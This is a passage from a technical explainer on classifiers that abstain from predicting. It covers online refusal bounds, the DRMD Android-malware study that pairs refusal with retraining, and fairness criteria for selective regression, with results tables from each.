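3. If they disagree, refuse with probability p. The outcome then shows which candidates were wrong, and the method discards them.
4. Otherwise, issue one of the predictions that the candidates propose.

Each time a bad candidate makes a mistake, the method has a chance p of refusing and checking that case, so the candidate makes about 1/p mistakes before the method catches it. Over T cases, the method makes at most about pT random refusals. For 10,000 cases, p = 1% gives up to 100 extra refusals and about 100 mistakes per bad candidate, while p = 10% gives up to 1,000 extra refusals and about 10 mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off, because the worst-case number of mistakes multiplied by the worst-case number of extra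 refusals must be at least on the order of T.

The guarantee counts extra refusals relative to the candidate that refuses least among those that make no mistakes on the whole stream. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes halfway through, the only such candidate may be the one that refuses everything, which makes the guarantee weak. Random refusals would still be useful. They are a fair sample of the cases the model would have answered, so a rise in their average loss would reveal the change.

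The "true outcome" recorded after a refusal may come from a source that makes mistakes. In one experiment, classifiers with data from 8 gas sensors could refer a case to a model with data from all 16, and the method treated that model's output as correct. A system that learns from such answers will also learn the source's mistakes.

### Retraining on refused cases

If a person examines each refused case, the answers can serve as new training data. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *DRMD*, tested this on classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. The data drift as ordinary apps gain features and malware writers try to avoid detection. They trained on the first year of each of two collections, Transcendent (2014–2018) and Hypercube (2021–2023), and tested on the later months. They described each app with either 10,000 features (Drebin) or 379 (Ramda).

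In one set of tests, the system refused the 400 most uncertain apps each month, retrained on labels for the 400 most uncertain apps, did both, or did neither. On average, 400 is about 9% of a month's apps. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that a typical company can review 80 apps a day, so reviewing 400 would take about five days. The table shows the F1 score out of 100, averaged over the months.

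| Data | Neither | Refusal only | Retraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 60.8 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 86.0 |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 44.4 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 58.0 | 62.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 49.7 | 55.0 | 60.4 | 66.2 |

Refusal alone raised the score by 4.7 to 14.1 points, and retraining alone raised it by 7.1 to 16.6. Refusal still added about 4 to 9 points when the system was already retraining. Refusing takes hard apps out of the score and leaves them to an analyst, while retraining improves the predictions themselves. Both select the most uncertain apps, so one analyst review could settle a refused app and also supply a label for retraining.

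McFadden and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent that labels each app "harmless" or "malware", or refuses. If the agent refuses an app it would have classified correctly, it receives a penalty of ten times the reward for the correct answer. If it would have been wrong, it receives a reward of a tenth of the penalty for the wrong answer. Each refusal also carries a fixed penalty. The next table gives the scores when this fixed penalty is 0.1, with the average number of refusals a month in brackets. In the last column, the system adds other uncertain apps to the refused ones, or drops some, so that it always retrains on 400 apps a month.

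| Data | Refusal, no retraining | Retraining on refused apps | Retraining on 400 apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 67.4 (53) | 62.5 (8) | 79.0 (31) |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 53.8 (630) | 67.4 (947) | 58.9 (675) |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 61.1 (242) | 59.2 (7) | 74.4 (54) |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 55.4 (592) | 66.0 (460) | 66.6 (339) |

With the Drebin features, the agent that retrained on its refusals soon refused only seven or eight apps a month, so it got hardly any new labels and did worse than an agent that refused more and never retrained. Guaranteeing it 400 labels a month raised its score by more than 15 points with few additional refusals. In the second row, the same rule cut the labels from 947 to 400, and the score fell. The number of new labels seems to explain these differences better than the refusals do, although each figure comes from a single run.

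Learning from refusals is therefore a reason for a system to refuse more often than the current case alone would justify. This doesn't apply to the demand model, which gets a new label every day whether or not it predicts.

### Unequal effects across groups

Refusing can lower the average error overall but raise it for some groups. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* shows this with a model that predicts the annual medical expenses of 662 women and 338 men. As the model refused more cases, its error fell for the women and rose for the men.

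The paper explains the effect with an artificial example. Two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the mean outcome is X₁ + X₂ for everyone. Only the noise variance differs between groups:

majority (90%): 0.1 · X₁ + 0.15 · X₂

minority (10%): 0.1 · X₁ + 0.15 · (1 − X₂)

A model that doesn't know who belongs to which group sees the weighted average of the two:

0.015 + 0.1 · X₁ + 0.12 · X₂

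It therefore treats a high X₂ as a sign of an unreliable prediction. This is correct for the majority, but for the minority a high X₂ is a sign of a reliable prediction. The table shows the mean squared error on the answered cases, calculated from these formulas.

| Policy | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Refuse the half with the highest average variance | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
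| Refuse the half with the highest X₁ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The model refuses half of each group, so comparing refusal rates would not reveal the problem. The harm comes from refusing the wrong half of the minority. Ignoring X₂ when deciding whom to refuse removes the harm but raises the overall error.

In this example, a distribution shift that changes the mix of groups also changes the relation between the visible inputs and the noise. If the originally smaller group made up more than about 74% of cases, refusing by average variance would give a higher overall error than answering everyone.

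*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* proposes that every group's selective risk should fall, or at least not rise, whenever coverage falls. It proves that this holds if the model predicts from a representation Φ(X) of the inputs for which the outcome has the same mean and variance in every group:

E[Y | Φ(X), group] = E[Y | Φ(X)] and Var[Y | Φ(X), group] = Var[Y | Φ(X)]

The model must predict that mean and use that variance as its reliability estimate. The estimate then equals the expected loss in each group, so a stricter threshold always removes the cases with the highest expected loss in every group. A stronger condition, called sufficiency, requires the whole distribution of the outcome to be the same across groups.

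To approximate these conditions, the method adds a penalty to a neural network's training loss. It fits a separate predictor for each group on top of the shared representation, then measures how much better the predictor for a person's own group performs than the predictor for a randomly drawn group. The difference is zero if the representation already contains everything the group reveals about the outcome. The method requires group labels during training but not when making predictions.

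With the penalty for sufficiency, the area under the men's risk–coverage curve in the medical data fell from 0.044 to 0.017, and the area for everyone from 0.037 to 0.020. The method was less successful at predicting crime rates in 1,994 US communities, where the area for communities with a larger Black population fell from 0.035 to 0.030, about as much as results varied between runs, and the overall area rose slightly. Both conditions refer to the training distribution, so they may no longer hold after a change that affects one group more than another.

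Selective risk also leaves out the people for whom the model refuses to predict. How they fare depends on the fallback, which may be less accurate for one group. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, rely on the fallback to correct unfairness. Their classifier also refuses confident predictions that look discriminatory because similar people in a favoured group received better decisions. It gives the reasons to a human reviewer. If a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it without human review. The refusals help only if the reviewer's decisions are fairer than the model's.
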